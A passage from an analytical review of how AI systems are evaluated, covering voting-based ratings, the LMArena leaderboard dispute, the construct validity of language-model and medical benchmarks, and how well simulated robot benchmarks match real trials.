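No rule that always returns a definite winner can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. In an invented contest with five events, C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. A rule with Condorcet consistency has to choose C. A rule that gives two points for first place and one for second in each event has population consistency, but it ties A and C at six points each. The evaluator has to decide which property matters more.

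Lanctot and colleagues prefer *maximal lotteries*, a rule that has all three properties because it can return probabilities instead of a single winner. Let $M(x, y)$ be the number of tasks that rank $x$ above $y$ minus the number that rank $y$ above $x$. The rule looks for probabilities $p$ such that

$$p^{\top} M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative set of probabilities } q.$$

This is again an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and it gives the same mix as before in the copy-of-C example. Here both sides choose players, unlike in Nash averaging on tasks. Every task still counts as a vote, so the method can't discard 50 of the 54 Atari games.

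The voting approach ignores margins, so a player that wins a task narrowly gets the same vote as one that wins it easily. It also doesn't protect against copied tasks, because ten copies of a task have ten votes. Lanctot and colleagues accept this in exchange for letting evaluators weight tasks. Liu and colleagues consider it a serious weakness on a site where anyone can submit prompts.

When no best play is known, comparative ratings can still be tested by how well they predict new results. Lanctot and colleagues did this with 31,049 online Diplomacy games played by people. They ranked the players using most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order to their ranking in 3,000 others. Copeland's method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, another voting rule,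 which awards points for each place, did significantly worse than Elo.

The experiment did not include maximal lotteries, which would have required a table of margins with about 2.8 billion entries for the 52,958 players. It also tested predictions only within one community of players.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also influence a leaderboard by deciding which models appear on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million LMArena comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed them too rarely.

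Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is roughly what a standard error of 5 points would produce. But it also cites a score with a margin of ±27, or a standard error of about 14 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 28 points too high. The bias therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version gets.

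LMArena is right that fresh votes reduce this bias. If the earlier votes still count, adding an equal number of new ones halves it. But private testing also lets developers learn what voters like, and fresh votes don't undo that. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators said that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

Llama 4 is a reason to doubt this. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version. The first score may have accurately measured how much voters liked the customised model, but anyone who used it to choose the downloadable one would have been relying on the wrong model's score.

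Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. The operators disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of the data and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%. Their finding that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data doesn't depend on how open models are defined.

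They also found that training on LMArena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment is good evidence that access to the site's data helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how much that access would raise a live score.

Another complaint was that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from comparisons, though the official list of retired models had only 47. The Bradley-Terry method uses shared opponents to compare models that never faced each other. If those opponents disappear, fewer results connect older models to newer ones, and the comparison becomes less reliable.

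LMArena has since adopted some of the recommendations. According to its policy, it now publishes a list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before release. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score made public and suggested limiting developers to three versions at a time. Neither equilibrium ratings nor voting rules would correct for the withheld results, because both are calculated only from the results that are available.

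### What the top of the ranking leaves open

An equilibrium rating of zero means something very different from the zero exploitability of perfect play. Exploitability covers every possible opponent, while an equilibrium rating depends only on the listed players and, in the three-player version, the listed prompts. Three beginners who beat one another in a cycle get the same ratings as three masters who do so. If a master joins the beginners and beats them all, the beginners' ratings fall even though their play hasn't changed.

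In chess, strong programs provide an outside reference. Google said at Game Arena's launch that engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier language model "without a doubt". The top model on the chess leaderboard was therefore far from perfect play, which nobody could have learned from its rating. Werewolf has no equivalent of Stockfish, so Gemini 3 Pro's first place in that game in January 2026 could reflect nearly perfect play or play that a good human group would easily beat.

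The ratings also can't show which ability the game measures. Kelly writes that Werewolf tests communication, negotiation and dealing with ambiguity, which AI agents need when they work with people. But a model could earn an equally high equilibrium rating by learning to recognise how other language models write when they lie, and that skill might be useless with people.

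## Whether different language model benchmarks measure the same ability

The most common way to evaluate language models is with tests that have an answer key. These tests resemble solved games because a model's score doesn't depend on opponents and a perfect score is fixed. A model that answers 70% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly scores 70% no matter who else takes the test. But people usually want to know whether a model can reason or knows medicine, not how it does on the particular questions, and a correct answer key doesn't show that the questions measure those abilities.

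Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its developers make the broader claim that it is also useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. However, some of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension, and the score doesn't separate this from reasoning. Models also do considerably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because their training data contained some of the originals.

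### How 445 benchmarks define and sample what they measure

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers, and used GPT-4o mini to screen out those that didn't fit, which left 522. A team of 29 experts reduced these to 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (0.524), so the review's percentages are approximate.

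Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all papers gave a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people, so two correct scores for it could measure different abilities.

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that could test the same ability. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that uses easy-to-handle numbers because it bans calculators. A model's score on AIME questions wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare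 results.

The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark developers. They should define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also check for leaked questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the conclusions they draw from scores. Measuring only the intended ability may require extra tests. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could lose points for formatting even if its answer was correct. Testing separately whether models can produce the format would show how often this happens.

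These figures describe how developers justify their benchmarks. They don't show how many scores are misleading, because a benchmark can be good even if nobody has written down why.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for evidence of validity in the scores themselves. The starting point was a *latent factor model*, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. For one language model,

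$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ lists its test scores, $f$ lists its abilities, and $L$ gives the weight of each ability in each test. The last term, $e$, covers whatever is peculiar to a test, such as confusing wording. Suppose a test has a weight of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.1 on reading. A model that is one unit above average in mathematics and average in reading should then score 0.8 units above average.

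Researchers see only the scores, from which they estimate the factors and each test's weights on them. High weights for two mathematics tests on the same factor are evidence of convergent validity, and a low weight for a history test on that factor is evidence of discriminant validity.

Size complicates this for language models. Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so a factor that looks like an ability may mostly reflect the number of parameters, $n$. Kearns therefore made each ability depend on size:

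$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon.$$

Here $w$ is the effect of size on each ability, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also used an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores, because scores level off near the rate of random guessing and near 100%.

The data covered 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks range from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between task scores was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the estimated effect of model size. In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The new model had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

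Kearns concludes that the single large factor was a proxy for size. But a version of the analysis that used the S-shaped curve but left out size found almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split up the large factor, and adding size made little difference.

To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the top 20%. The table includes principal component analysis, which summarises scores more simply but does not account for errors specific to one test.

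| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters only | 3.561 |
| Principal component analysis of the other tasks | 1.473 |
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |

Scores on other tasks predicted a language model's score on an omitted task much better than its size did, so the tasks have something in common besides the effect of size. Kearns's model did not predict significantly better than principal component analysis (p = 0.637), and about 70% of its advantage came from one task. The omitted tasks all came from the same benchmark and used the same multiple-choice format, so good predictions here are only weak evidence that the method would work for an open-ended task.

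### Strong models do well at everything

Two benchmarks can correlate closely even if they measure different abilities, because a strong model does well on both. Shadarevian and colleagues used a partial correlation to adjust for this in their card games. In an invented example of this adjustment, eight models take a multiple-choice quiz about negotiation and then negotiate with people. Four of them score 40 on a measure of general ability and four score 80.

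| | Four weaker models (general ability 40) | Four stronger models (general ability 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 50, 50, 30, 30 | 90, 90, 70, 70 |
| Negotiation result | 50, 30, 50, 30 | 90, 70, 90, 70 |

The quiz and the negotiation results correlate at 0.80, which looks like good evidence for the quiz. But each also correlates with general ability at $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, so the partial correlation is

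$$\frac{0.8 - \sqrt{0.8} \times \sqrt{0.8}}{1 - 0.8} = 0.$$

The quiz score can separate strong models from weak ones, as a geography test could, but it doesn't predict which of several models with equal general ability negotiates better.

The adjustment works only if the measure of general ability is accurate. Suppose the evaluator has a noisier measure, which correlates at 0.80 with both the quiz and the negotiations. The partial correlation is then (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44. This looks like evidence of a shared negotiating skill, although there is no such skill in the example.

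Parameter count is a noisy measure of this kind, since it explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in Kearns's tasks. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could still come from general differences between models, such as better training data. A similar doubt applies to *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance in its scores, and 76.8% after an adjustment for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is some evidence that the factor isn't just fluid reasoning, but it could still reflect other general strengths. An adjustment can also remove too much. If the general measure includes negotiation tasks, adjusting for it removes part of the skill that the evaluator wants to detect.

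Release dates create the same problem as size, because newer models are usually better at most things. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on each of twelve benchmarks in July 2026. Release date explained about half the variance in the largest factor. Comparing only models from the same few months would reduce this effect.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Gold vs. Translation*. They asked whether a translation of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam, could replace tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For 29 models, they predicted each local test score from model size and reading comprehension in that language, then checked whether the translated exam improved the prediction.

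| Local test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Extra variance that translated MMLU explained |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.9 points |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points (not significant) |

The first two tests show why a high correlation isn't enough. The translated exam ranked models much like the Danish citizenship test did, but added very little to what size and reading comprehension already predicted. Thellmann and colleagues found that four of the seven local tests robustly added predictive value, while the evidence for two was fragile and the test of facts about Sweden added no significant value. The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so either its content or its format could explain the result.

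They also repeated the analysis leaving out one model family at a time, and again with English MMLU scores as another control. A convincing test of a negotiation benchmark would need similar checks. It would measure general ability with several non-negotiation tasks, control for release date and model family, and compare negotiation tests in different formats.

### Medical exams and patient records

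Correlations between benchmarks can't show how well any of them predicts performance in practice. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, with real cases. They matched each question to ten physicians' notes from a large hospital in which the assessment and plan included the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis. They then tested seven language models on both the questions and the real cases.

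| Model | MedQA | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Average accuracy fell from 61% on the exam to 36% on the patient cases, and the models' ranking did not carry over. Llama 3, for example, ranked sixth on the exam and first on the patient cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but it is −0.06 when calculated from the figures in the table. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73, so a larger study could still find a fairly strong relationship.

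GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its low score may partly reflect refusals, but leaving GPT-4 out raises the correlation only to about 0.18. The real cases also offered no answer choices and contained much more irrelevant detail. All seven models are old, and newer ones might handle such cases better.

The last column suggests that the exam has some value. Alaa and colleagues point out that the models' accuracy on cases matched to questions they answered correctly was only a little higher than their overall accuracy, averaging 45% compared with 36%. But the overall figure includes those same cases. Because every question had ten matched cases, the table implies an accuracy of only about 23% on cases matched to questions the models got wrong. The models were therefore about twice as accurate on cases related to questions they had answered correctly, although some topics may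 simply be easier in both settings. In this sample, exam results gave some indication of which topics a model could handle but almost none of which model to choose.

Performance can drop even further when people are involved. AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) cites a 2025 study of language models as medical assistants in which performance fell from 95% in evaluation to 34% in deployment. The AIhub article attributes such gaps to unstated assumptions about people's conversations with the model and what they do afterwards. *Position*, a paper on clinical AI, recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deploying them.

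### Does a common factor justify predictions about new tasks?

Some researchers think that benchmarks share enough for a single number to predict performance on other tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make the strongest case. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks using the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

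$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. Apart from $\alpha_b$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opposing player, so the capability scale, like the Bradley-Terry scale, has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark.

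The capability numbers explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' "time horizons", which the evaluator METR derives from how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The fit with time horizons is better evidence than agreement between multiple-choice tests, because time horizons come from a different kind of task. But both measures rise with release date, so the 85% doesn't show that the capability number can be used to choose between models released in the same month.

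Zhu's results also support summarizing a model's ability with a single number. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in scores on economic benchmarks, such as GDPval, which tests professional work. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but they did worse than the average with a different family of prediction methods. Zhu left out only one benchmark at a time, so the predictions could use scores from the other economic benchmarks. Leaving out all four economic benchmarks together would have been a harder test of extrapolation to a new kind of work.

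Many other analyses find a large common factor. It explained almost 70% of the variance in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The second paper interprets this as a sign that existing benchmarks are too similar. A common factor across a narrow set of tests is weak evidence about tasks outside that set.

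Models also have particular strengths that a single score doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Epoch AI publishes an index, the ECI, based on the same method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes Epoch AI's warning that specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain".

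The evidence that models are becoming more specialised is weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main factor's share fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but the later figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also removed the main factor from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. An average close to this would be expected anyway, because all five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so what remained of each model's scores had to add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4.

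The other side argues that evaluators need a separate argument for every use of a score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. Providers would supply evidence of what a system can and can't do, and organisations that deploy it would have to justify relying on that evidence in their own setting. The MedQA results are the best support for this view, since the exam is a respected test with a sound key, yet scores on it didn't predict how the models ranked on related patient cases. The facts about Sweden also support it.

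Before anyone has tested two very different models on a new task, the common factor still gives a reasonable guess about which will do better. It is much less reliable for choosing between similar models, and it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough to use in a hospital. Those decisions need results from the intended use, though requiring a new study for every minor application would be expensive.

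*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a validity framework by Salaudeen and colleagues to evaluations of whether people could lose control of AI agents. It examines whether each evaluation measures the intended construct, covers all of it and generalises to other settings. It omits the framework's criterion check, which would compare scores with an established gold-standard measure, because no such measure exists for these constructs.

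## Robots: checking simulated benchmarks against real trials

Researchers check simulated robot benchmarks by running the same control programs in a simulator and on physical robots, then comparing the results. Whether a real robot completes the task is an outside criterion that few people would dispute. The real success rate doesn't show how close a program is to the best possible one, but it has a fixed scale from 0 to 100% and doesn't depend on which other programs were tested.

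Roboticists call such a control program a *policy*. Most of the policies below take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output movements of a robot arm. Real trials are slow because someone usually has to put the objects back after every attempt.

### The visual gap and the physical gap

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common robot arms. The tested policies had learned from real data and could behave unusually in a simulator for two reasons. Simulated images may not look like the camera images the policies learned from (the visual gap). The simulated arm may move differently in response to the same command, or objects may slide and tip in the wrong way (the physical gap).

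To make the simulation look more like the real scene, Li and colleagues put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and copied the textures of real objects onto the simulated ones. To match the arm's movements, they replayed commands recorded on the real robot and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. Before this adjustment, the simulated gripper missed a can that the real one had picked up.

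One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. To check whether this was a quirk of the simulator, the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X, which showed that the weakness found in simulation was real.

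### Three measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \, \sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 if the policies' real success rates, plotted against their simulated ones, lie exactly on a rising line. This can happen even if every simulated rate is half the real one, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the rates match. The *rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates.

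Li and colleagues wanted a measure that penalises a simulator more for confusing a good policy with a bad one than for confusing two similar policies. They proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV:

$$\text{violation}(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big],$$

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; \text{violation}(i,j).$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two policies rank in a different order in the simulator than in the real trials, and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator misorders it with, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

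Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time on a real robot. One simulator swaps the scores of the first two, and another swaps the last two:

| Simulated success rates | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 80%, 20% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 80%, 20%, 75% | −0.36 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

In the first case, two policies have a violation of 0.05 and the third has none, for an average of about 0.03. In the second, the violations are 0, 0.55 and 0.55, for an average of about 0.37. The rank correlation is the same for both simulators, although the second would lead a developer to choose a policy that usually fails over one that usually works.

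MMRV has its own weakness, which is that it can't be large when the real success rates are close together. If three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 70% of the time and a simulator ranks them in exactly the reverse order, its MMRV is only 0.08. MMRV also ignores how large the simulator's error is. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and in eight of them the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, but the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. MMRV for that comparison is 0.05, although the simulator put the policy that did slightly worse in reality 36 points ahead.

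### High correlations in 2024 and 2026

Li and colleagues compared six policies on one of their two robots. Averaged over three kinds of task, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.924, and MMRV was 0.056. Another method, which takes less work, checks how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations. Its correlation was only 0.308, and its MMRV was 0.375.

Partly closing the visual gap could make the simulator's ranking of policies less accurate. In drawer tasks with three policies, MMRV was 0.087 with the simulator's original images and 0.050 after the researchers matched the background, the drawer and the robot. It rose to 0.142 when they matched only the background and drawer. They suspect that the mismatched parts of the image disrupted the policies.

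Researchers have reported even closer agreement for several newer systems. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics simulator with a *world model*, a video generator that predicts the next camera images from the policy's action. The policy reacts to these images, and the process repeats for 30 seconds of video. GPT-4o then scores the attempt from 0 to 5, with partial credit allowed because objects sometimes vanish from the generated video through no fault of the policy. Jeon and colleagues compared the scores with the leaderboard of *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which a network of evaluators tests policies on real robots.

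*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) used conventional physics and more than 230,000 indoor scenes. Its real results for picking up objects came from 752 RoboArena tasks. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a single workspace from a short video and ran its own real trials, 15 per policy and task. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also built its scenes from video.

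| Study | Policies compared | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.989 | – |
| Kim and colleagues, picking | at least 6 | 0.96 | – |
| Sato and colleagues, two tasks | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues, seven tasks | 5 on four tasks, 3 on the others | 0.911 on average | 0.018 |

The figure of "at least 6" policies follows from the rank correlation of 0.98 that Kim and colleagues report, because five policies can't produce that value. They had fewer real trials for opening and closing things such as drawers and cabinets, where the correlations were also positive but had wider error bars.

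Ranawaka and colleagues also ran their policies in an earlier simulator, PolaRiS, and its average correlation with real trials was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better when policies first train briefly on its simulated data, which these policies did not. A published correlation therefore depends on the policies, tasks and preparation as well as the simulator.

### What raises the agreement

The broadest comparison of simulators is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 attempts on real robots and 11,800 in three simulators. They varied the scene's appearance, the objects, their layout and the wording of the instruction. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results.

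| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Objects | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Good agreement with real trials in one kind of test did not reliably predict good agreement in another. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real trials when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed. SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation with the real results was 0.402, less than half of what its developers had found with other policies and tasks.

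Some of this variation is probably noise. If a simulator ranked five policies at random, the rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rankings from the real trials are also uncertain. Each policy had at most about 45 attempts for each kind of change, so the difference between two real success rates could have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

REALM had the best average and came closest to reproducing which changes hurt the policies most. Both on real robots and in REALM, new objects hurt the policies most, followed by new layouts. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt them far more than new objects did. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should look realistic and make policies fail in realistic ways. This is plausible, but the three simulators differ in many respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

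Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved MMRV to 0.015. Too much of this training may hide how well a policy handles new situations, because the policy can start to repeat fixed movements. In another experiment, replacing the banana in one simulated task with five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber, changed the success rates but not the ranking of the policies.

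### Whether success rates carry over

Sato and colleagues found that success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in real trials in five of their six comparisons, and equal in the sixth. With 15 trials, one success changes the rate by 6.7 points, so each gap amounts to only one or two successes. But the five errors are all in the same direction, which makes it less likely that they are due to chance alone.

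Other simulators instead overestimate performance. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of policy at various stages of training. On three of four tasks, scores in their world model tended to be slightly higher than in real trials. Simulated success rates can also be accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), they differed from real ones by an average of 2.41 points. Since the error can go either way, an evaluator who needs an actual success rate has to measure the error with real trials.

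*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated attempts. The evaluator repeats 50 of these on a real robot, with the objects arranged as they were in each simulation, and the policy succeeds 30 times, compared with 35 in simulation. The real success rate in these pairs is 10 percentage points lower, so the evaluator lowers the overall estimate from 70% to 60%.

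The simulation helps more the better it predicts the results of individual attempts. In one of the paper's tests, the correlation between paired attempts was about −0.05, and running more simulations did not narrow the uncertainty. A simulator can have this problem even if it ranks policies correctly, because it may get each policy's average right without predicting which arrangements of objects will be difficult for that policy.

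### How one weak policy can produce a high correlation

In the example with the 80%, 75% and 20% policies, the simulator that swapped the first two had a Pearson correlation of 0.989, the same figure Jeon and colleagues report for RoboWorld. The correlation is that high almost entirely because the third policy is so much weaker than the others. Without that policy, the correlation across the two remaining pairs of scores is −1.

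The same thing can happen with real data. *AnyRank* (2026) compared the real performance of seven RoboArena policies with their results in Ctrl-World, a world model. The correlation was high when one policy, PG-Bin, was included, but Ctrl-World ranked the other six poorly. A separate set of 20 real trials per policy also ranked those six poorly, so the simulator isn't the only cause. Policies this similar are hard to rank from a small number of trials, whether real or simulated.

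Ctrl-World did much better in *BWM* (2026), with a correlation of 0.986. That test used five versions of one policy, chosen to differ in ability. It also compared Ctrl-World with another simulator rather than with a real robot, so it doesn't show whether either simulator is realistic.

Many validation studies include policies of very different strength. Three of the six policies in SIMPLER's main test were the same model at the start of training, after 15% of training, and at the end. Sato and colleagues added a third type of policy to widen the range of performance. Including such different policies is reasonable if developers want to know whether training is working at all, but ranking them correctly is weak evidence that a simulator can show which of two good policies is better. With only three policies, a random ranking is also correct one time in six.

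Real trials can't always settle such a choice either. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two policies on five tasks, and one policy clearly won in the real trials on only two. Results from both versions of the simulated scenes matched the real result on one of these two tasks but not on the other. The researchers didn't report MMRV because they had no reliable real ranking to compare with. Small details of a test can also change the gap between similar policies. In simulated picking tasks, Kim and colleagues found that a 14-point gap between two related policies shrank to less than one point when the instructions used verbs common in the training data.

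### When nobody can repeat the real scene

Simulated benchmarks can grow much faster than the real trials needed to check them. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, automatically turned videos from existing robot datasets into simulated scenes. They tested six policies and collected 8,749 human judgments about which of two simulated attempts was better. The humans and an AI judge ranked the policies identically. But both saw only simulated attempts, so their agreement doesn't show that the simulation is realistic.

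A full check would have required rebuilding the scenes in the videos with the same objects, textures and camera positions. The researchers did this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. The same two policies succeeded in simulation and in reality, and the third failed in both. Coin flips would have matched all three real results one time in eight.

This result may not extend to the rest of the benchmark. The policy X-VLA was among the best in scenes based on one dataset but scored zero in scenes based on another, where RoboVLM came first. All the policies also scored higher in four SIMPLER scenes than in the 70 scenes that Jangir and colleagues built from the same source dataset. Only more real trials could show which set of scenes reflects real performance more accurately.

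### RoboArena as the reference

RoboArena is a stronger reference than another simulator because its results come from physical robots. Evaluators choose their own tasks and settings, run two policies, and say which did better. The original ranking used more than 600 comparisons of seven policies, or about 30 for each pair if they were evenly spread. The ranking only shows how policies compare with each other, so the top policy could still fail at most household tasks.

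The agreement Jeon and colleagues found with RoboArena is also limited, because each of their 4,186 simulated attempts started from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial. This is a good test of whether a world model can reproduce the benchmark, and it took only about 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. It doesn't test whether the ranking would hold in other homes or on other robots, since RoboArena uses one standard robot setup.

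Jeon et al. and Kim et al. both used RoboArena as their reference for real performance, and probably many of the same policies, so their high correlations are not independent confirmations. If RoboArena's evaluators chose tasks that favour one policy, both studies would share that bias.

### What the same check would need in Diplomacy or a simulated society

The check works in robotics because the simulator does not affect whether the real robot picks up the can. An evaluation of Diplomacy programs would need a criterion equally independent of the simulated games. Results against a second group of programs would be a poor criterion, because both groups could share the same conventions.

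Games with people are a better criterion, and the tournament with Diplodocus, the program trained to stay close to human play, resembles the robotics design. Four programs played both with people and in a separate pool of programs. If we treat the pool as the simulation and the games with people as the real trials, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.90 and MMRV is 0.005. By robotics standards, the pool would look like an excellent simulator.

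Adding a fifth program, SearchBot, which did far better with people than in the pool, sharply lowers the correlation, to 0.37. The comparison isn't clean, because SearchBot faced different people and mostly played under a different scoring rule. But it shows that a correlation across four programs is weak evidence about how a fifth will do.

To check a simulated society, researchers would first have to decide which real outcome it should predict. They could compare a simulated business with a real one. If they used a simulated town to test whether agents keep agreements over several weeks, they would need to let the same agents deal with real people for several weeks and count how many agreements the agents kept.

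## Persistent worlds: scoring agents where nobody wins

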